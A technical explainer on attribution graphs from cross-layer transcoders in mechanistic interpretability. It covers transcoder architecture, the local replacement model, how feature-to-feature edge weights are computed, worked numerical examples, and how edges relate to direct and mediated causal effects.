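# Direct feature-to-feature edges in attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders

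## Features, cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. Most of its nodes are features, sparsely active units that often match a concept a person can name, such as "about to say a state capital". Its weighted edges show how much one node contributed to another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by the steps they compute. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders and applied them to an 18-layer research model. A companion paper applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

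The graph describes a stand-in for the original language model (the underlying model). In the stand-in, learned features replace some of the underlying model's parts. What an edge can show therefore depends on how researchers build the stand-in.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each position a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one vector per token position and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

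$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each component only adds to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 12, though later additions may cancel it. An early component can therefore act directly on a late one, which is why an edge can span several layers.

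Attention heads, the terms inside the sum over $h$, move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how strongly the current position draws on each earlier one. It then copies information by multiplying the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adding the weighted result to the current position. The literature calls these two separable steps QK and OV, respectively. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the text, but once the pattern is given, copying is linear, so doubling the vectors a head copies doubles what it adds.

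MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP passes the vector at that position through many neurons that each apply a nonlinear function, and much of the model's nonlinear computation happens there. Normalization is also nonlinear, because before a component receives the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a number that depends on the stream itself, called the normalization denominator.

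Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poorly suited as nodes in a graph. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must overlap with others. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up some of the features that overlap with it. A network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons also respond to several features without superposition, when the feature directions are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons.

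### Why transcoders replaced sparse autoencoders

The first widely used tool for extracting features from superposition was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that reproduces a vector from the underlying model through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active. This layer is usually at least 32 times as wide as the input, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs.

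An SAE describes what a vector contains at one place in the model but not how the model computed it from earlier vectors, which is a serious gap for circuit analysis. An SAE feature before an MLP affects an SAE feature after it through all of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The standard estimate of this influence multiplies the earlier feature's activation by a gradient taken through the MLP, which changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem using a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature drives some later feature, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

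A transcoder is a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation. Because features replace the MLP's nonlinear computation, the direct path from one feature's decoder to a later feature's encoder passes only through residual stream additions and attention heads. This path is linear once the attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed. The earlier feature's influence on the later one is then a fixed weight times the earlier feature's activation, so there is no need to estimate a gradient through thousands of neurons.

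Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. This was a small test, but they also found transcoders comparable to or better than SAEs on sparsity and fidelity in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

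Researchers disagree more about whether a graph needs learned features at all. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret at high activations, but that zeroing out the lower activations damaged the model's behaviour considerably more than substituting transcoder features did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing graphs at matched L0, the average number of units active per token. It scores each graph by how much of the route from prompt to output runs through the chosen units instead of through unexplained remainders. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, the public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep only a set number of the largest activations, did not.

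### The cross-layer transcoder

Training a separate transcoder for each MLP produces many duplicate features, because the same concept tends to appear in successive layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features persist through a few layers and combine into a third. Dictionaries trained separately on each layer would show 13 features, with many arrows that mostly connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would show three features. The paper also suggests that neighbouring MLPs may perform a single computational step together, almost in parallel, in which case splitting the step by layer would be artificial. It cautions that the causal description given by cross-layer features "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

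The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) puts this idea to work. In the definition of Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT has a set of features for every MLP layer of the underlying model, numbered 1 to $L$. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features that read at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder vector, and its product with $x^{\ell}$ is that feature's preactivation. JumpReLU passes a preactivation through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise, so most features are inactive on most tokens.

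Now let $y^{\ell}$ be the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The CLT reconstructs it as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum runs over all layers up to and including $\ell$. The CLT for Anthropic's research model has 17 layers, because one of the model's 18 layers has no MLP. In this CLT, a feature that reads at layer 3 has 15 decoder vectors, one each for layers 3 to 17. Fourteen of these write to layers after layer 3, and these writes are called skip-layer writes. The 15 vectors may point in different directions, but the same activation, computed at layer 3, scales them all.

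A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same kind of encoder but only one decoder per feature. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, set the two architectures side by side and write the PLT reconstruction, with a constant bias vector, as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

A PLT feature at layer 3 can still affect layer 12 because its output stays in the residual stream. However, it does not help reconstruct the MLP outputs at layers 4 to 17, so other features must do that.

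The extra decoders make CLTs compute-intensive, since a 17-layer CLT has 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for the PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs still perform comparably to PLTs or better for the same training compute, because they need fewer features in total. Hanna and colleagues say that CLTs give sparser circuits but are harder to train. CLTs remain fairly rare outside the large companies, although Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features per layer for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

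Training adjusts all layers of the CLT jointly to minimize the sum of two quantities. One is the squared reconstruction error over all layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The other is a sparsity penalty over all $N$ features in each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

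Here $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however active it is, and the penalty roughly counts active features. Because the norm covers all the decoder vectors together, a feature with many skip-layer writes still counts as one, which affects how readily a CLT skips steps. Training rewards correct MLP outputs from few features, but neither quantity compares the CLT's intermediate steps with those of the underlying model, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the steps agree.

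Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position.

### The replacement model

A trained CLT can replace the language model's MLPs. At each MLP's input, the resulting replacement model computes the activations of the CLT features that read there. It then replaces the MLP's output with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the sum of the writes to that layer from features in the same layer and all earlier ones. The attention heads run as usual and recompute their patterns.

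Running the replacement model is a demanding test of the CLT. During training, the CLT received residual streams only from the underlying model. In the replacement model, it receives streams that its own imperfect reconstructions have already altered, so errors can build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the two models had the same most likely next token. With the largest CLT for the research model, the tokens matched on 50% of prompts. The match rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than PLTs.

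The 50% figure applies to moderately hard predictions that the underlying model got right. The researchers sampled short passages at random from the Pile, a public collection of training text, excluding its books. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only cases in which the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The rate would presumably be higher on ordinary running text, which has many near-certain tokens, but the published figure does not measure that.

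### The local replacement model

A stand-in that picks a different token half the time is a shaky basis for explaining any single output. For each prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, in three steps on top of replacing the MLPs:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt, record every attention pattern, and use these recorded patterns in place of fresh ones.
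2. Record the normalization denominators from the same run and hold them fixed too.
3. At every layer and token position, subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the true MLP output, and add the difference back in as a constant.

The resulting model exactly reproduces the underlying model on that prompt. Both models begin with the same embeddings. With the same attention patterns and normalization denominators, attention adds the same vectors, so the CLT features at the first MLP receive the same input as in the underlying model. Their reconstruction plus the constant equals the true MLP output by construction. The next layer therefore starts from an identical residual stream, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits.

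Freezing also removes every nonlinearity except the features' thresholds, so a feature's preactivation becomes a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. However, the model no longer accounts for any effect a feature has on attention patterns. In one example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main contribution was through the attention patterns. This limitation does not come from the CLT, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses PLTs to study the Qwen-3 family of open models, freezes the same quantities and notes the same limitation.

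The constants guarantee an exact match for any CLT, so the match is not evidence that the features capture how the underlying model works. If every decoder vector were zero, the reconstructions would also be zero, the constants would contain every MLP output in full, and the logits would still match exactly, though no feature explained anything. Even small constants would not prove that the features capture the model's workings. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges in its limitations section that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function, one whose outputs diverge from the underlying model's on unfamiliar inputs.

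Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. To test whether two models share a mechanism, one has to move away from that point by changing something inside both models and comparing their responses. They call the degree of agreement under such changes mechanistic faithfulness.

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model for one prompt, and it has four types of node:

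- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten.
- Feature nodes stand for the CLT features active on the prompt, with a separate node for each token position where a feature is active.
- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes stand for the constants of step 3, each being the part of one MLP output, at one layer and token position, that the features fail to reconstruct.

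Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because errors are constants in the local replacement model, even though the MLP outputs they came from had causes in the underlying model.

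## How an edge between two features is computed

Each edge in an attribution graph has a weight, which measures how much the source node adds to the target feature's preactivation, or to a logit, in the local replacement model. A negative weight means that the source lowers the preactivation or logit. Ameisen and colleagues find that when the research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

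Dunefsky and colleagues used the basic calculation with per-layer transcoders before cross-layer transcoders were introduced. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders to get a graph that is strictly linear given the attention patterns, so they could compute each node's effect without approximation. Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to features that write to many layers.

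### The formula

Let $s$ be a source feature that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and let $t$ be a target feature that reads at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The factors are:

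- $a_s$, the source's activation on this prompt.
- $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$, the decoder vector with which the source writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$.
- $J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}$, a matrix that describes how a vector added at layer $\ell$ and position $c_s$ changes the input to the MLP at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$.
- $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$, the target's encoder vector, which picks out the part of that input to which the target responds.

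Everything after $a_s$ makes up $w_{s \to t}$, the amount by which the target's preactivation changes when the source's activation rises by one and every other node stays fixed.

The sum over the source feature's decoder vectors stops one layer before the target because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. For an edge from a feature at layer 3 to a feature at layer 12, the sum covers nine decoder vectors (layers 3 to 11), eight of which are skip-layer writes. The graph shows only the total, so a reader cannot tell which writes produced it. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum would have one term.

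The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. Ameisen and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, so the calculation treats them as constants. An ordinary Jacobian of a transformer would include the effects of these nonlinear parts. With them held constant, a change can travel only along the residual stream and through the copying step of attention heads. Influence that passes through another feature appears in the graph as a chain of separate edges.

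### Paths through the residual stream and attention heads

The Jacobian is a sum over paths. At each layer, a vector can stay where it is in the residual stream, or an attention head can copy it to the same or a later position. Staying multiplies the vector by the identity matrix $I$, which leaves it unchanged. Copying through head $h$ multiplies it by the head's fixed matrix $OV_h$ and by the attention weight $\alpha^h$ that the later position gives to the earlier one. The appendix of *Circuit Tracing* writes this as

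$$J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = I \ \text{ or } \ \alpha^{h_i}\, OV_{h_i}$$

where $p$ runs over all paths from the starting layer and position to the target's, and $i$ runs over the steps of a path. The number of paths grows very quickly. With 12 heads per layer, a single token position and ten layers to cross, there are $13^{10}$ paths, or about 138 billion. In practice nobody lists them, because a backward pass through the model computes their sum directly.

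One path uses no attention head. Ameisen and colleagues call its contribution residual-direct and the contribution of all other paths attention-direct. The residual-direct path exists only when source and target are at the same token position, since only attention moves information between positions. In the acronym example, the edges from features on the word "Digital" to "say D" features at the end of the prompt are therefore entirely attention-direct.

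For the residual-direct path, $J$ is the identity, so the effect per unit of activation reduces to an inner product called the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \right\rangle$$

The virtual weight depends only on the CLT's learned vectors, so it is the same on every prompt. (Ameisen and colleagues sometimes also use the term for the whole of $w_{s \to t}$, which varies between prompts.) However, if the encoder reads a normalized residual stream, the frozen denominator rescales the weight by a factor that changes from prompt to prompt. This factor is always positive, so it cannot change the weight's sign. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method in a small program, multiplies the encoder vector by this factor.

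The attention-direct part also uses fixed decoder vectors, $OV$ matrices and encoder vectors, but the attention patterns that scale each path vary from prompt to prompt.

A finished edge is the sum of both parts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this discards useful structure, because the edge no longer shows which heads carried the influence. Some heads have a recognizable function, such as a successor head that might systematically turn "X" features into "X+1" features. The two parts can also have opposite signs, so a small edge may be the sum of two large contributions that mostly cancel.

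### Virtual weights and interference

Virtual weights do not depend on the prompt, but interference makes them unreliable as a general wiring diagram of the replacement model. Feature vectors overlap, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. That weight can be large even for two features that are never active on the same text, in which case it has no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

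A similar problem affects connections to output tokens. One feature in the study clearly promotes the answer "15", but it also raises the logits of "gag", "duty" and "temper". This does little harm, since "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible next word when "15" is.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source $i$ and a target $j$, it is

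$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is zero if the features are never active together. Ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated concepts from the game feature's list. However, some connections with tiny virtual weights rose to the top because their features often occur together, so the ranking reflects co-occurrence as well as wiring. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is rarely active alongside it.

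Another remedy is to restrict the analysis to a narrow domain. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 fed into features for specific pairs of final digits, such as 9 and 0.

Interference affects single-prompt attribution graphs less because they contain only active features. If two features are never active on the same prompt, no graph has an edge between them. Two unrelated features that happen to be active on the same prompt can still have an edge, and it contributes to the target's preactivation like any other edge.

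### Why the incoming edges add up

The other kinds of edge follow the same pattern. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector takes the place of the activation times the decoder vectors:

$$A_{s \to t} = v_s^{T}\, J_{c_s,\ell_s \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $v_s$ is the token's embedding or the reconstruction error. If the target is a logit, the token's unembedding vector replaces the encoder vector. This is the direction in the final residual stream that raises that token's logit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes first subtracting the average unembedding vector of all tokens. This removes contributions that raise every logit equally, which don't change the probabilities.

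With these edges included, the preactivation $h_t$ of a target feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The target feature's preactivation is the inner product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, which is a sum of vectors. In the local replacement model, everything in the stream comes from embeddings, features or errors. Attention heads also add vectors, but these are weighted copies of what was already in the stream at earlier layers, so they can be traced back to the same sources. Because the inner product is linear, the preactivation splits into one term per source node, and each term is that node's edge to the target.

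*Circuit Tracing* prints this sum with $w_{s \to t}$ in place of $A_{s \to t}$. This must be a slip, because $w_{s \to t}$ leaves out the source's activation, so a feature would contribute the same amount however active it was. The paper's introduction correctly describes each feature's activity as the sum of its input edges, up to the threshold.

*One Nonlinearity Left* supports the corrected version with a numerical check. The check uses a toy CLT with eight layers and 96 features per layer, and compares each preactivation with the sum of activation times weight over all sources, plus the embedding edge. The largest discrepancy was $1.11 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The toy has no attention heads, so the check tests only the residual-direct part, but the same argument covers attention once its patterns are fixed.

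Some transcoders, including those of Draye and colleagues, have bias vectors. An encoder bias adds a constant that comes from no node to the preactivation, so the edges sum to the preactivation minus that constant. The edges account for the preactivation, before the threshold is applied. For an active feature, the preactivation equals the activation, but no single edge shows how close the target is to its threshold.

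### A worked example

This example has a two-dimensional residual stream, one token, no attention, and normalization denominators equal to 1. A source feature reads at layer 1 and has activation 2. Its decoder vectors are $(1, 0)$ for layer 1 and $(0.5, 1)$ for layer 2. A target feature reads at layer 3 with encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$. No other feature is active before layer 3, and the only reconstruction error is at layer 2.

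With no attention, $J$ is the identity, so each contribution is simply an inner product with $(1, 0.5)$:

| What enters the residual stream | Vector added | Contribution to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| Source's write to layer 1 | 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) | 2 |
| Source's write to layer 2 | 2 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 2) | 2 |
| Error at layer 2 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.3 |
| Total | (2.9, 2.2) | 4 |

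The edge from source to target is the sum of the two writes, $2 + 2 = 4$. The virtual weight gives the same answer. The decoder vectors sum to $(1.5, 1)$, the inner product of that sum with the encoder vector is 2, and multiplying by the source's activation gives 4. The embedding's edge of 0.3 and the error's edge of −0.3 cancel, so the target's preactivation is also 4. If the target's threshold is below 4, its activation is 4 as well.

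The two halves of the edge have different origins in the underlying model. The vector $(2, 0)$ represents output of the layer-1 MLP, at the layer where the source reads. The vector $(1, 2)$ represents output of the layer-2 MLP, which the underlying model computes from the residual stream at layer 2 but the CLT predicts from a feature at layer 1. Half of the edge therefore depends on a prediction of the layer-2 MLP's output. The prediction is roughly right in this example, where adding the error gives the true output, $(0.6, 2.2)$. This doesn't settle whether an effect that the underlying model produces through a second MLP should count as direct.

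To add attention to the example, suppose the source is at an earlier token than the target, and a single head in layer 3 copies from the source's position with attention weight 0.5 and an $OV$ matrix equal to the identity. By layer 3, the source has added $(3, 2)$ to the stream at its own position. The head copies half of this, $(1.5, 1)$, to the target's position, where it contributes $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ to the target's input. The edge is therefore 2, and all of it is attention-direct.

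### One backward pass per target

All edges into a given target share the same encoder vector, so it is efficient to compute them together, working backwards from the target. Once the local replacement model is in place, the procedure for one target is:

1. Insert the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the MLP input where the target reads.
2. Run a backward pass with the stop-gradients in place. This produces a vector at every earlier layer and position, equal to $J$ times the encoder vector.
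3. For each embedding or error node, take the inner product of its vector with the backward vector at the same place.
4. For each source feature, do the same with its decoder vector at every layer it writes to before the target, add up the results, and multiply by the source's activation.

One backward pass yields the edges from every possible source. Taking a gradient introduces no approximation error here because the derivative of a linear function is the same everywhere. Hanna and colleagues explain that earlier ways of measuring a feature's importance gave up either speed or accuracy. Setting each feature to zero and rerunning the model takes a separate forward pass per feature, while gradient methods that work through the model's nonlinearities are faster but less accurate.

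Repeating the procedure for every target fills in the whole graph, and the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 2,000 feature nodes, so it needs about 2,000 backward passes and has up to about two million edges between features. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the logits and compute incoming edges only for the features that currently seem most influential, which builds the most important parts of the graph first.

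Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the public release of circuit-tracer, a library that Hanna and colleagues created, in May 2025. The library takes a language model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and returns the edge weights as an adjacency matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. It can also start from a combination of logits, such as the difference between two candidate answers, to trace why the model scored one higher than the other. In version 0.5.0, the default settings process backward passes in batches of 256 and cap the graph at 7,500 feature nodes. The cap matters for long prompts because doubling the number of nodes quadruples the size of the matrix.

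Users normally view a pruned graph. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500, so the visible edges into a node may not add up to its preactivation.

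## What counts as direct influence and what as mediated

Papers on attribution graphs usually describe an edge as one node's direct effect on another. In causal inference, a direct effect is the part of a cause's influence that doesn't pass through a chosen set of intermediate variables, called mediators. The same effect can therefore be direct under one choice of mediators and indirect under another. In the worked example, the edge of 4 is entirely direct if the mediators are the cross-layer transcoder's features, but only half of it is direct if they are the underlying model's MLPs.

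### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure but gives some patients headaches, and those patients take ibuprofen, which raises blood pressure. Ibuprofen is then a mediator, and there are four effects to distinguish:

- The total effect is the change in blood pressure from taking the drug when patients take as much ibuprofen as they like.
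- The controlled direct effect is the change from taking the drug when doctors give everyone the same fixed dose of ibuprofen.
- The natural direct effect is the change when patients take the drug but only as much ibuprofen as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when patients do not take the drug but take as much ibuprofen as the drug would have led them to take.

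In symbols, let $Y(x, m)$ be the outcome when the cause has value $x$ and the mediator has value $m$, and let $M(x)$ be the value that the mediator takes on its own when the cause is $x$. For a change in the cause from $x_0$ to $x_1$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0)) \\
\text{controlled direct effect at } m &= Y(x_1, m) - Y(x_0, m) \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0)) \\
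\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))
\end{aligned}$$

The two direct effects can differ when the cause and the mediator interact. If ibuprofen weakens the drug, the controlled direct effect shrinks as the fixed ibuprofen dose rises. The natural direct effect has only one value, because it uses the dose that patients would take without the drug.

In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues applied these ideas to gender bias in language models, with individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Language models suit the method well because a researcher can run a model twice and copy a neuron's value from one run into the other, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. Path patching, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes a component's contribution along chosen paths through the network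 and leaves its contribution along all other paths unchanged.

### An edge as a controlled direct effect

For an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, the outcome is the target's preactivation in the local replacement model. The cause is the source's activation, which changes from zero to its actual value $a_s$, and the mediators are all the other features. Since incoming edges add up, the preactivation is

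$$h_t = a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \sum_{u \neq s} A_{u \to t}$$

where $u$ runs over the other source nodes. If every other feature keeps a fixed activation, switching the source on changes only the first term. The controlled direct effect is therefore $a_s w_{s \to t}$, which is the edge weight $A_{s \to t}$.

The sum over the other nodes cancels regardless of their values, so the controlled direct effect is the same at every setting of the mediators. The natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with the mediators set to the values they would have with the source off, so it also equals the edge weight.

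Linearity also makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. If the other features can respond to the source, their contribution to the target's preactivation changes as well, and that change is the natural indirect effect. Each feature's threshold makes its own response nonlinear, but the sum is still exact because the target's preactivation is linear in the resulting activations. In a model with interactions, the direct and indirect effects generally don't sum to the total.

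An edge weight doesn't measure the source's direct effect on the target's activation, because that effect also depends on the target's other inputs. Suppose a target has a threshold of 3 and a preactivation of 4, and one incoming edge contributes 2. Removing that edge lowers the preactivation to 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 4 to 0. If other inputs had raised the preactivation to 6, removing the same edge would have lowered the activation only from 6 to 4.

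*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes edge weights as exact direct effects, conditional on the model's attention patterns and normalization denominators. "Exact" refers to the local replacement model, and the underlying model may not have a matching direct effect. For CLTs, whether it does depends on which mediators one considers.

### Two meanings of "direct"

An edge is direct in one sense if no other feature lies between its source and target. Every edge in an attribution graph is direct in this sense because the calculation treats all other features' outputs as constants.

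An edge can also be direct in the sense that no MLP of the underlying model lies between source and target. A CLT edge generally meets this standard only in part. Its sum over decoder vectors splits into a term for the source's own layer and a term for its skip-layer writes:

$$A_{s \to t} = \underbrace{a_s \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell_s}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell_s \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}}_{\text{write to the source's own layer}} \;+\; \underbrace{a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s + 1}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}}_{\text{skip-layer writes}}$$

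The first term represents output of the MLP at the source's layer, which reaches the target only through the residual stream and attention heads. The second term represents output of later MLPs. In the underlying model, those MLPs read from the residual stream, so any influence the source's layer has on their output passes through their neurons.

In the worked example, holding the layer-2 MLP's output at its true value, $(0.6, 2.2)$, while removing the source's write to layer 1 separates the two terms. The embedding then contributes 0.3 to the target and the layer-2 output contributes 1.7. The preactivation therefore falls from 4 to 2, so only 2 of the edge's 4 is direct with respect to the underlying model's MLPs.

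The other 2 is a prediction that the layer-2 MLP produces $(1, 2)$ in response to what the source represents. If it does, the underlying model's total effect is 4, half of it mediated by that MLP. If the MLP produces this output for some other reason, the total effect is only 2, but the edge weight is still 4.

The two meanings coincide for an edge in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, because a PLT feature writes only to its own layer's MLP output, so the second term is empty. If the layer-2 MLP responds to the source, a PLT graph must show this as a path through a layer-2 feature or leave it in an error node.

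The wording in the literature can hide the difference between direct influence in the local replacement model and in the underlying model. In the acronym graph, features for words such as "Digital" have direct edges to the "DAG" logit as well as longer paths to it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the direct edges as paths in the local replacement model that don't "touch" another MLP layer, which is correct because the CLT replaces the MLPs there. In the underlying model, the same edge may include the work of many MLPs at the position of "Digital", since the source features can write to all of those MLPs' outputs.

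### Influence along longer paths

A feature can also affect a target through other features, which is called mediated influence. To measure it, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total for each target, so that the edges into any node sum to 1:

$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}$$

They then add up the powers of this matrix:

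$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a path is the product of the normalized weights along it. The matrix $\bar{A}$ holds the direct edges, $\bar{A}^2$ holds the summed strengths of all two-step paths, and so on. Edges never run backwards, so no path is longer than the depth of the graph, and only finitely many powers are nonzero. Their sum is $B$, whose entries are influence scores that combine the direct edge with all longer paths. Subtracting $\bar{A}$ from $B$ leaves the mediated influence.

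Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's importance to the output by averaging its influence scores on the logit nodes, weighted by each token's probability, and they use this number for pruning. Every node's incoming weights sum to 1 and all paths begin at embeddings or error nodes, so the total influence of these starting nodes on a logit is also 1. The scores can therefore be read as shares of the total influence.

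Taking absolute values discards the difference between promoting and suppressing. Suppose a target feature has incoming edges of +3 from a source feature, −3 from a mediating feature and +4 from the embedding of another token. The mediating feature gets all its input from the source, so switching off the source also switches off the mediator and removes both contributions. The target's preactivation stays at 4, so the source has no total effect on it.

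After normalization, the edges into the target are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the edge into the mediator is 1. The source's influence score is $0.3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.6$, while the embedding's is 0.4, even though the embedding alone accounts for the target's net preactivation. Adding the source's signed paths before normalization would give $3 - 3 = 0$, the correct total effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. That would lower the source's score to about 0.43 but also remove the suppressing path from the calculation.

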